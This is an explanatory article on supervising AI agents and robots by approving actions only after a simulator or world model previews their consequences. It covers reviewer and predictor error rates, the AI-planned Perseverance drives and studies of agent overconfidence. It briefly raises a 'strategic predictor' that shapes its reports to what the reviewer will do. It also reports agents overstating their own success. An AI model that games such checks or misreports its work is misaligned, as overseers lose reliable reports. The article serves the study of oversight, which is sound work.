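# Approving an Agent's Actions by Inspecting Their Predicted Consequences

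## How approval on predicted consequences works

Approval on predicted consequences is a way to supervise a machine that can act by itself. The machine proposes an action and waits. A simulator or a trained model forecasts what the action would do, a person or a checking program inspects the forecast, and the action goes ahead only if the forecast is acceptable. Mars rover teams and some robot operators work this way. Researchers have built versions for chemical plants and language-model agents, which are language models with tools for sending messages, editing files or operating equipment.

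Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that an action can look safe now, change the environment, and cause harm only later. If a forecast reveals that harm while the action is still a proposal, the action is easy to stop. The scheme works only if the forecast is right and the person or program inspecting it interprets it correctly.

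### The loop

The *agent* is the system that proposes actions and carries them out if approved, such as a robot, a plant controller or a language model with tools. The *predictor* forecasts what a proposed action would do. It may be a hand-built simulator or a *world model*, a learned predictor that takes the current state and an action and outputs the next state. A *digital twin* is a simulator of one particular machine or plant that engineers keep updated to match the real one's current state. The *preview* is the forecast as presented to the *reviewer*, the person or automated checker with the power to approve or block the action. It may be a video, a trend line, a predicted screen or a paragraph of text. The *approval rule* is the stated condition that the preview must meet before the action may run.

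Distinguishing the predictor from the preview is useful because the reviewer may see far less than the predictor computes. For example, a simulator may compute half a million quantities while the reviewer looks at one line on a map.

Zhao and colleagues write the procedure out as an algorithm for language-model agents. The predictor *W* takes the current context *x*, the proposed action *a*, the safety policies *P* and a horizon *h*, and returns a forecast:

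*r* = *W*(*x*, *a*, *P*; *h*)

The forecast has three parts: whether the future state is risky, which policies it would violate, and a written reason. A gate *G* then turns the forecast *r* into a decision, *b* = *G*(*r*). If the decision is yes, the environment executes the action and returns a real observation. If it is no, the action does not run, and the agent receives feedback and proposes another action, which the predictor assesses from scratch.

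In their example, an agent is about to publish a summary report whose draft still contains private identifiers. The gate blocks publication, the agent redacts the draft, and the redacted version is checked as a new action. Approval covers one exact action, so the agent must ask again if it changes an argument or a tool. The algorithm must also specify what happens when a prediction request fails or the agent uses up its allowance of revisions. If the system executes the action whenever the predictor times out, the action goes ahead unchecked.

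The *horizon* is how far ahead the prediction reaches, in time or in steps. Zhao and colleagues count it in actions. Horizon 1 is the proposed action itself, and horizon 4 is the third action after it, considered alone rather than combined with the actions before it. A one-step preview can be perfectly accurate and still omit a problem that arises two steps ahead.

*PACT-WAM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) implements the whole loop for robot arms. Its model generates 16 actions and predicts the camera images that would follow each one. GPT-5.5 reviews the first 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps in four parallel requests. Each request returns approve, reject or unknown, and a reject or unknown also includes the earliest checkpoint at which trouble appears. The robot waits for the reviews, executes the longest approved stretch that ends before every reported problem, and then plans again. For example,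 if GPT-5.5 approves the first 4, 8 and 12 steps but the 16-step review finds a slipping grasp at step 8, the robot executes four steps and replans. If no stretch is approved, the robot draws a new proposal, up to three times, and then gives up. On three real tasks with 50 trials each, review raised the success rate from 78.0% to 86.7%, or about 13 more successes in 150 trials. The gain is useful, but with so few trials, chance could account for part of it.

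Human reviewers get simpler previews. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes animating the planned motion with a transparent, coloured robot, which the operator checks for collisions before the real robot moves. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the robot had to climb out of a car, the team inspected each motion beforehand because a fall would have lost them the contest.

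A single system can fill more than one of the roles of agent, predictor and reviewer. In the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the same language model plans a robot's motion and then inspects a preview of it. Zhao and colleagues use one model as both agent and predictor by default. This is convenient, but if the model overlooks a hazard when planning, it may well overlook it again when checking.

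### Reading, monitoring and sandboxing

Several common safeguards are easily confused with this scheme. The simplest is to show someone the action and ask for permission, without predicting its consequences. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, but the user has to work out the effects unaided. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably routine, as Anthropic concedes, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does make it hard to believe that users work out the consequences each time. A preview would show them the predicted consequences, but they could still ignore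 it.

Monitoring can use a prediction, as approval does, but it starts once the action is under way. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a verifier that uses a robot's latest observation and the future the robot had predicted to decide whether it should carry on or replan. *VIA* (2026), which describes a visual interface for robot control, notes that if the only feedback arrives after the robot has moved, every misjudged target wastes a real motion.

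The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) is harder to classify. Coloured spheres in an extended-reality display mark where the robot's gripper will go next, and the operator can take over before a bad motion happens. This is a preview, but the robot keeps moving unless the operator holds down a trigger, whereas under an approval scheme it would not act until the operator approved.

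Approval works well with monitoring. Auriga previews a motion, executes it, and stops the arm if any stage falls outside its tolerance. It then returns the measured deviation so that the model can recover starting from the arm's actual position.

Sandboxing replaces the forecast with a trial. The agent acts inside an isolated copy of its environment, and someone then keeps or discards the outcome. Wang (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, proposes operating-system support for this, in which each line of work gets its own copy of the files and the system either commits or discards the changes. Where a faithful copy exists, a trial is better evidence than a forecast, but discarding the copy doesn't reverse effects outside it. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast sandbox for agents, states that rolling back undoes nothing on remote systems, so a change to someone else's database would remain.

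Physical copies can also be inaccurate. Mars Daily reports that Dan Negrut, a mechanical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and collaborators found that Earth's stronger gravity makes sand firmer and less likely to shift under a vehicle's wheels. A trial on Earth can therefore make a rover look more capable than it would be in weaker gravity.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

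Anthropic's AI model Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, one of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and one of 246 metres on 10 December. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI.

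Approval in advance suits Mars missions because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, which leaves operators few other ways to oversee a rover. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues (2020) note that nobody can intervene in real time while Curiosity, an older rover, is driving, so the team depends on its onboard software. Rover teams also routinely check commands in simulation. NASA JPL's *RSVP for MSL* describes planning tools that emulate Curiosity's driving and arm commands.

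To propose a route for the rover, Claude analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

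Engineers then ran those commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says the run ensured that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Commands that are fully compatible with the software can still drive the rover into sand. The number of variables checked also does not measure how accurately the simulation predicts a drive.

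The reviewers did change the plan. Claude had planned without the pictures taken at ground level. Those pictures showed more clearly where sand ripples flanked a narrow corridor, and the rover drivers split the route more finely there. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* also shows that human drivers set the opening stretch of the 10 December drive from the rover's own pictures of the surface ahead. (JPL says that the AI worked from the same pictures and data as human planners do. That is hard to square with Anthropic's account unless JPL means the orbital data alone.)

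Anthropic credits the correction at the corridor to the photographs, not the simulation. The simulated rover drives over modelled ground, so the preview omits whatever the terrain model omits. Modelling the ground's shape isn't enough either. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that the geometric maps used by Perseverance's onboard navigation don't fully capture wheel slip. Loose ground can trap a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009.

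The engineers approved a range of possible paths rather than one exact route. Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, chooses the course between waypoints, but only inside "keep-in zones" that the planners mark. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate terrain for over 90% of the distance it has driven.

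After the rover sent back its data, the team drew its actual path over the planned one. NASA describes the two as matching very closely. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the planners also replayed the drive to see which alternatives the rover had considered and why it chose its path. Both drives went well, but two successes are too few to show how often the procedure would approve a bad route.

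### Four possible results

Every reviewed action ends in one of four ways, here with invented rover examples.

| | The action would have gone well | The action would have failed or done harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | *Right approval*: the rover reaches its waypoint | *False approval*: the ground looks firm in the preview and the wheels sink |
| **Reviewer blocks** | *False rejection*: the preview contains a hazard that isn't there, and the rover loses a day | *Right rejection*: the rover stays out of the sand |

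Only approved actions, the top row, can be checked against real outcomes. A blocked action never runs, so a team can't tell whether the rejection was correct. To find out, the team has to deliberately run some of the blocked actions in a safe environment.

Wrongly rejecting an action can do harm if the situation worsens during the delay. A false rejection is roughly harmless for a Mars rover, which stays where it is, but a chemical plant with a failed pump may be heading for a shutdown while the reviewer deliberates. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), who present *OperAItor*, a test system for language-model agents that respond to plant faults, warn that a validator with overly strict conditions can reject an intervention that would have helped.

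Error enters the loop at two places, the first of which is the preview. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a sequence of movements and an altered version of it from the same starting point on a real robot arm. The original succeeded and the altered version failed, but the world model predicted a success-like future for the failing one. The *optimism rate* is the share of actions that really fail whose preview shows success. *Risk recall* is the share of truly risky steps that the predictor flags as risky. Measured values vary widely between predictors. A low optimism rate alone proves little, because a predictor that always predicts failure has an optimism rate of zero but is useless.

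The second source of failure is the reviewer, who may misread a correct preview or fail to act on it. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and gave agents feedback based on what it did there. Safety violations still occurred later in the same runs. Some may have come from misuse of good information, but some surely came from reviewing one action at a time, since a correct verdict on one action does not establish that the next is safe.

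A little arithmetic shows how the two errors combine. Let *o* be the optimism rate, *g* the share of good-looking previews of failing actions that the reviewer approves, and *m* the share of bad-looking ones that the reviewer approves anyway. The share of failing actions that get through is then

*o* × *g* + (1 − *o*) × *m*

If the predictor has an optimism rate of 30%, and the reviewer approves every preview that looks good and 10% of those that correctly show trouble, then 37% of failing actions run. Perfect reading would lower that only to 30%, while a perfect predictor with the same reviewer would lower it to 10%. With other numbers the reviewer could be the bigger problem, so a team has to measure both error rates to know which one to fix.

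The formula assumes that *o* is a fixed property of the predictor. This is false for a *strategic predictor*, whose reports depend on what the reviewer will do with them.

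## Choosing what makes the prediction

A team must choose a predictor before it can measure that predictor's optimism rate. The choice determines what the reviewer can see, how far ahead the preview reaches, and how likely the predictor is to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Kinds of predictor

| Predictor | What goes in | What comes out | What a reviewer can see | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
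| Physics simulator or digital twin | The current state, the commands and a hand-built model of the machine and its surroundings | Every simulated quantity at every time step | Any of those quantities, as numbers, plots or an animation | Whatever nobody modelled |
| Video world model | Recent camera images and the planned movements | Future camera images | A short film | Forces, weights and anything out of shot |
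| Latent world model | Recent observations and the planned movements | Lists of numbers that summarise the future scene | Nothing directly | Details that its training gave it no reason to keep |
| Language model | A written account of the situation and the proposed action | A written account of the next state | A paragraph | Anything the text leaves unmentioned |
| Screen predictor | A screenshot and the proposed click or keystroke | The next screenshot | A picture of the screen | Effects that don't show on screen, such as a change on a remote server |

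Engineers write a simulator's physics by hand, so when a preview is wrong they can search the simulator for the faulty assumption. A digital twin can also supply training data for a learned predictor. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a robot system whose world model learned only from data generated in a digital twin of the workspace. Any mistake in the twin can then pass into the learned model, where it is harder to find.

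Video world models learn from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for how a bag crumples. According to *Verify2Act*, they take a lot of computation to run, and their images become less accurate over long predictions. They can also break rules that a simulator would enforce. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a model to predict the next images of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. When they shrank the model, it predicted that a box would go through a wall, and it left out a tile they had painted blue. A reviewer would probably notice the box, but the missing tile is harder to notice because nothing in the predicted image shows that it should be there.

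A latent world model avoids the computation needed to generate images. An encoder compresses the current observation into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts how that list will change under the planned actions. People can't read the list, so the system needs a way to translate it. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) describes a system that decodes the predicted state into an image. A vision-language model, a language model that also reads images, then scores the image against the task. Training determines what information the list retains. Chung and colleagues had to add a penalty for errors anywhere in the image so that their model would keep features with no bearing on the agent's reward. Without a similar measure, a model may drop an object that the agent has no reason to avoid, such as a vase.

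A language model can predict the next state in words instead of pictures. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, measured how often such predictions are right. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the task, the current observation and an action, and had it write what it would observe next. In a text game of household chores, an automated judge marked 46% of its predictions correct before training on real outcomes and 57% after. In a science game, the same training raised accuracy from 37% to 72%. Qwen2.5-7B is small by 2026 standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

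Another of their results is more likely to hold up over time. They trained a second copy of the model on outcomes taken from the wrong moments of the game. The accuracy of its forecasts in the household game fell to 27%, yet it succeeded in 35% of its attempts at the chores, compared with 37% for the correctly trained copy and 11% for the untrained model. An agent that does its job better after this kind of training has not necessarily become a better predictor, so a team that wants to rely on its forecasts has to test them directly.

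For agents that operate ordinary software, the natural preview of an action is the next screen. *Computer-Using World Model* presents CUWM, a two-stage predictor for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A vision-language model uses the screenshot and the proposed action to describe what will change, for instance that column H becomes selected. An image editor then redraws the screenshot to match. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 rated the descriptions 0.69, up from 0.60 without training. The text on the redrawn screens scored 0.72 for legibility and accuracy, compared with 0.31 when an untrained image editor worked directly from the action. Despite this large improvement, a reviewer checking figures in a spreadsheet needs far more reliable text.

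The CUWM researchers also let four agents preview several candidate actions before choosing one. Predicted screenshots helped all four a little. GPT-4o's task score, for example, rose from 0.456 to 0.472. With the written description added, all four did worse than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no preview. The researchers suspect that the text and the image sometimes contradicted each other. A fuller preview may therefore not always help a reviewer.

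### A robot pipeline step by step: FOREWARN

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present FOREWARN, which combines a latent world model with a vision-language model to give forecasts in sentences. It makes these forecasts for a robot arm that picks up cups, bags of chips and forks.

1. A control policy that learned from 100 human demonstrations generates 100 candidate plans. Each has 64 steps, or about four seconds of movement.
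2. The system merges similar plans until six distinct ones remain.
3. An encoder compresses the current camera images and the arm's position, and the world model predicts 64 future latent states for each plan.
4. A vision-language model, which the researchers fine-tuned to read latent states, describes each predicted outcome in words, such as that the robot grasps the cup by its handle.
5. The same model reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction, and chooses the plan that the robot will carry out.

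The whole process takes 3.7 seconds. The world model accounts for only 0.1 seconds of that, and the rest is spent on describing and choosing. The world model's training data included failed attempts as well as successes. A model trained only on examples of cups being picked up safely would have little basis for predicting that one will fall.

The descriptions were right 82% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-4o predicted images decoded from the same world model, its descriptions were right only 35% of the time. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, so this gap doesn't show that latent states make better previews than images. With real camera images of what happened, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, so even with a flawless video preview it would have been wrong about half the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well read such images better.

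Choosing among previews raised the robot's success rate over 20 trials per task from 30% to 80% with the cup, from 20% to 70% with the bag and from 10% to 70% with the fork. A simple classifier that read the latent states and predicted success or failure did equally well. When the researchers changed the instructions, for example by warning that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier's success rates fell to 0%, 10% and 20%, while FOREWARN still achieved 80%, 70% and 60%. The classifier did worse because it had learned one fixed standard of success. FOREWARN first describes what will happen and then judges it against the instruction, so a new instruction changes the verdict without retraining.

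FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all six are bad. An approval scheme needs a way to reject every plan, so *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the vision-language model answer "none of the above". It also uses a statistical method called conformal prediction rather than relying directly on the model's confidence. People mark the correct options in a set of trial runs. For each run, the method records the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option, and it uses these records to set a cutoff. In use, the system keeps every option above the cutoff. If one plan remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to step in and correct its movements.

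The user sets an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and the method guarantees that the options it keeps include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided the robot's later work resembles the trial runs. The guarantee applies to the choice among descriptions, so it seems to offer little protection when the world model convincingly describes something that won't happen.

Other systems from 2026 divide the work differently. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a visual verifier that chooses among the proposals of general-purpose robot policies without retraining them. *Verify2Act* reverses FOREWARN's arrangement by using the vision-language model only to propose plans, which a latent world model and a trained critic then check. The final check therefore depends on a model that learned how objects move, but the system loses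 the readable sentence that FOREWARN produces.

### How far ahead to predict

A longer horizon can reveal later harm, but it takes more computation and lets errors build up, because a learned model predicts each state from its previous prediction. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with a perfect one to test whether these errors are the main obstacle to planning far ahead.

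Their planner controls a simulated robot arm on sixteen tasks. It imagines *K* steps of each candidate plan *a* and compares the imagined states with a target *L* steps away. Each plan's score is its closest approach to the target:

*J*(*a*) = min [1 − cos(*ẑ*(*k*), *z*(*L*))], for *k* = 1, …, *K*

Here *ẑ*(*k*) is the predicted latent state after *k* steps and *z*(*L*) is the latent state of the target. A lower score is better. To find the range over which these scores are useful, Alrasheed and colleagues compared an expert's next moves with 100 random alternatives and required the expert's moves to score better than at least 90 of them. With *K* set to five, the best models passed for targets up to ten steps away, and the worst passed for targets up to five steps away. The tasks take 16 to 53 steps.

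Then the researchers gave the planner the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Imagining only five steps ahead, the planner reached targets five steps away 92% of the time and targets twenty steps away 41% of the time. With the learned model, it reached the farther targets 40% of the time, so prediction error explained almost none of the failure at that distance. The planner failed mostly because five imagined steps show very little about whether a plan will reach a target twenty steps away. A good plan may even begin by moving away from the target, as when the gripper has to get into position before a grasp.

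Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range, but predicting further ahead did. With the same amount of computation, planning all the way to the goal raised success from 30% to 47%. Giving the planner subgoals five steps ahead raised it to 76%, although these came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a working robot would not have. Within its range, using the model to choose among eight actions proposed by an existing robot policy raised success from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the actions the policy proposed were good enough.

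A human reviewer doesn't score plans by their distance from a target, so these percentages don't carry over to approval, but the point about length does. Yuan and colleagues ran into the same problem, since the model judging the outcomes of very short movements often can't distinguish them. The team should first work out how long after the action the damage would become visible, then make the preview extend at least that far. If no predictor is reliable for that long, the team can split the job into stages and require approval for each, provided the machine can safely wait in between.

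### Predicting the world and predicting the agent

Predicting further ahead also requires predicting what the agent will do. Many robot policies plan a short burst of movement and then look again, so any preview that runs past the burst depends on the policy's next plan. Yuan and colleagues handle this by alternating between the world model and the policy. The world model predicts the image at the end of the burst, the policy plans its next burst from that image, and the cycle repeats. Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty with language-model agents when they forecast the third action after the one under review.

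In 2024, Chung and colleagues compared two ways of predicting an agent's later actions. The first is to read the agent's internal plan. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches ahead before each move, and the researchers gave a separate predictor the sequence of moves it had explored most. The predictor got all of MuZero's next five moves right 87% of the time with that sequence and 40% of the time without it. MuZero may still depart from the plan, because it searches again at every step.

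The other way is to run the agent inside a world model and watch what it does. The researchers tried this on two agents without readable plans, and with an accurate world model it worked even better than reading MuZero's plan. When they made the world model worse, predictions of actions generally lost more accuracy under simulation than under plan-reading. An agent shown a garbled scene unlike anything in its training may do something it would never do in the real scene. For predictions of an event (whether the agent would step on the blue tile), neither method consistently lost less accuracy than the other.

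A preview can mispredict the agent's actions even when it models the physics correctly. A team can avoid part of this problem by approving only a fixed sequence of actions, because the preview then doesn't have to predict the agent's later choices.

### How independent the predictor should be

Having the agent predict the consequences of its own action takes the fewest resources, but the prediction comes from the same context as the action, including any misreading that led to it. A second call to the same model with a fresh prompt excludes the agent's reasoning, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A separate model or a simulator also makes mistakes, but is more likely to make them on different cases.

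It is easy to underestimate how much it helps if the checker makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent and the checker are each tested alone on 1,000 situations that each contain a hazard, and each overlooks 100. If they fail independently, the checker will miss about 10 of the agent's 100. If they share a blind spot, it might miss 80. The checker's own error rate is 10% in both cases, so the team has to test it on the hazards that the agent missed to tell the two cases apart.

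### How well agents forecast their own success

In studies of self-prediction, agents mostly estimate the probability that they will succeed. This estimate gives less information than a full preview, but an agent that wrongly expects to succeed will probably describe a successful outcome in a preview too.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine jobs in a row, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. After seeing their own failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, but some Claude models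 learned to turn down more jobs, and their earnings rose.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used a second call to the same model, which could read the code for 100 software tasks but not run or change anything. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked agents for a forecast from the task description alone, before they began work at the command line. Overestimates are in percentage points.

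| Study | Model | Actual success | Overestimate before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 |

Gemini's average forecast was 99%, which is useless for deciding what to approve. Suvarna and colleagues found overestimates two to three points larger on a harder set of command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success on one of those tasks, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

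Newer models still have this problem. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering tasks lasting 4 to 18 hours. Afterwards, each model read the log of its own run and predicted its score on hidden test cases. All fourteen guessed too high, by 21 points on average, even though predicting a score after the run should be easier than predicting it beforehand. The models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true score 80% of the time, but did so in 55% of runs.

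*AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents usually overestimate how long they will take, so the optimism bias does not extend to everything an agent predicts about itself. GPT-6 Astra's median forecast was 15 minutes, and its median running time was 10. A team therefore has to check each kind of forecast separately instead of applying one general correction for optimism.

Training can make a model's confidence in its own success more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the model mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a reviewer needs to do when deciding whether to approve a particular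 plan.

Using a different model, especially a stronger one, can also help. Suvarna and colleagues had models pick the attempt most likely to succeed from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. Random picks succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen's own picks 54%, and GLM-5.2's 65%. But models from different companies can share a bias. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right, so the models' agreement was weak evidence that a plan would work. When the researchers instead showed the models finished code and told them to look for bugs, the three agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared judgments were right.

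Independent evidence matters as much as an independent model. The agents that Cole and colleagues studied checked their work a great deal. In half the runs they also named the risk that it would not hold up on new cases, but their forecasts in those runs were just as inflated. The researchers gave some finished runs another hour with instructions to validate every change, and the scores did not improve. The agents were testing their work on the same examples they had used to build it. In the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on those examples and then scored zero on the hidden ones.

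## Testing the predictor before relying on it

A team can misjudge a predictor if it compares previews only with successful runs like those in the predictor's training data. A better test uses actions whose outcomes the team already knows, including many failures. The predictor previews each action, and the team counts how often the preview matches what happened.

### Choosing the test actions

The test should include failures that start from the same state as a success. Suppose every failure starts with a cup at the edge of the table, and every success starts with the cup in the middle. A predictor could get every case right from the cup's starting position alone, and then wrongly predict success when a robot drops a cup that started in the middle.

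Training data often have the same gap, and Xu and colleagues give a short proof of why it matters. Let *x* be the starting situation, and suppose the data contain only one action for each situation, *a* = π(*x*). For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*) there is another predictor, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)), that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If the data also contain an action that fails from the same situation, *h* must give both actions the same forecast, so it can't fit both outcomes. The proof explains why data full of successes do little to stop models from ignoring actions, though it doesn't establish that trained models do ignore them.

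*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on pairs that varied the starting state instead of the action. Each pair consisted of two nearly identical images with opposite futures. For example, one image shows a box just short of its tipping point at a table edge, and the other shows it slightly further out. A model got credit only if it predicted both futures correctly. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs, but the best model earned it for only 18.3%. The models did worse than guessing because they usually showed the same outcome for both images. A model that always does this still gets half of the individual clips right, so a team that scores clips one at a time could easily overlook the problem.

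*What-If World* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares different actions from the same scene. In one case, one grasp should lift a dark cap and the other should miss, but the cap ended in the same state in both of the model's videos.

The test should also include altered actions that still succeed. Luo and colleagues moved some objects by the same distance as before but without crossing the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often after these harmless moves as after the decisive ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words from the same images, changed its answer for 61% of decisive moves and only 15% of harmless ones. The images therefore contained the necessary information, and for some tasks a written forecast may be a better preview than a video.

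Even a perfect predictor would sometimes disagree with the recorded outcome, because a robot can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running the same robot policies twice from the same simulated scenes. Success rates in the two sets of runs correlated at 0.94. The best of the seven world models reached only 0.60, so chance variation explains little of its error.

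### Optimism, false rejections and AUROC

Alongside the optimism rate, *o* (failures shown as successes), a team needs the *false rejection rate*, *r*, which is the share of successful actions whose preview shows failure. For language-model agents, researchers often report risk recall instead of optimism, and a predictor that flags 70% of risky steps is optimistic about the other 30%. (Readers of the original papers should check which error "false positive" means. Xu and colleagues use it for a success that the model marks as a failure, while other researchers use it for the reverse.)

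Suppose that a share *f* of all proposed actions would fail, and that the reviewer approves exactly those whose preview shows success. The share of approved actions that fail is then

*f* × *o* / [*f* × *o* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)]

This is smaller than *f* only when *o* + *r* is less than 1. If the sum is greater than 1, approved actions fail more often than unchecked ones.

When a predictor gives a score, both rates depend on the cut-off the team sets for approval. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate successes from failures across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing predictors, but the reviewer will approve or block actions at one particular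 cut-off, so the team still has to pick it and measure *o* and *r* there.

### Why good video and accurate averages are not enough

Video quality is much easier to measure than any of this. *WorldArena* (2026) is a benchmark that scores world models on 16 measures of video quality, including sharpness and lighting, and separately on three kinds of robot task. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), the ranking by video quality does not match the ranking by usefulness. The paper also reports that in another benchmark, RoboWM-Bench, video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out what a video showed.

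A video-quality score can miss a large improvement in the plausibility of a single model's videos. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on recorded robot movements. They then altered the movements, had the model generate videos of the results, and rewarded it for avoiding visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. The extra training slightly lowered an overall video-quality score, from 72.8 to 72.5, but the share of 160 test videos in which people saw an implausible interaction between the robot and an object fell from 48% to 6%. That share still doesn't measure optimism, because a video can be free of visible defects and show the wrong outcome.

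Average accuracy does involve real outcomes, but it can't replace the optimism rate, because a reviewer has to decide about one action at a time. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a world model whose predicted success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, over 90 sessions per policy. That is excellent for choosing between policies, but a predictor can get the overall success rate right and still be wrong about many individual actions. Suppose 60 of 100 actions succeed, and the predictor shows success for 40 of those 60 and for 20 of the 40 that fail. Its predicted success rate would be exactly right, at 60%, but its optimism rate would be 50%.

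Li and colleagues report both kinds of figure. Four robot policies performed 240 trials in a simulator, and two world models predicted a video of each trial from the recorded movements. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed success. The researchers grouped the trials by policy, task and difficulty, and compared predicted with actual success rates in each group. The average error was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World, an earlier world model for robot arms, and 7.08 points for DreamTrue.

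| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 (18%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 (14%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Successes predicted in total (96 in reality) | 109 | 97 |

DreamTrue's overall total is off by one, although it got 23 individual trials wrong, because its mistakes in the two directions almost cancel. It is still the better predictor on every row, but its training data included recordings from the same family of simulated tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

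A model can also predict average success rates accurately and still be wrong about how actions fail. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and checked whether world models predicted how policies differed in the stages where they failed. For the model that best tracked success rates, the correlation between predicted and observed differences was 0.05. The models also underestimated the effect of small changes to a scene in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an increase. A reviewer relying on those four models could approve an action that worked before the bottle was turned but would now fail every time.

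### Making failures from successes

Robot datasets contain few failures, and even fewer that share a starting state with a success. Xu and colleagues made their own:

1. They took a successful demonstration and identified when the robot approached, grasped, carried and placed the object.
2. They altered the movements from a chosen moment and left everything before it unchanged. The alterations were overshooting the object, gripping too weakly, releasing too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, shaking at the moment of contact, and tilting the wrist.
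3. They repeated each alteration at several levels of severity.
4. They ran every altered sequence from the original starting scene and recorded whether the task succeeded.

The last step is slow, especially on a real robot, but essential. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, so assuming that they all failed would have made most of the labels wrong. Even at the highest severity, the slip alteration caused only 5 failures in 56 runs, while early release caused 40.

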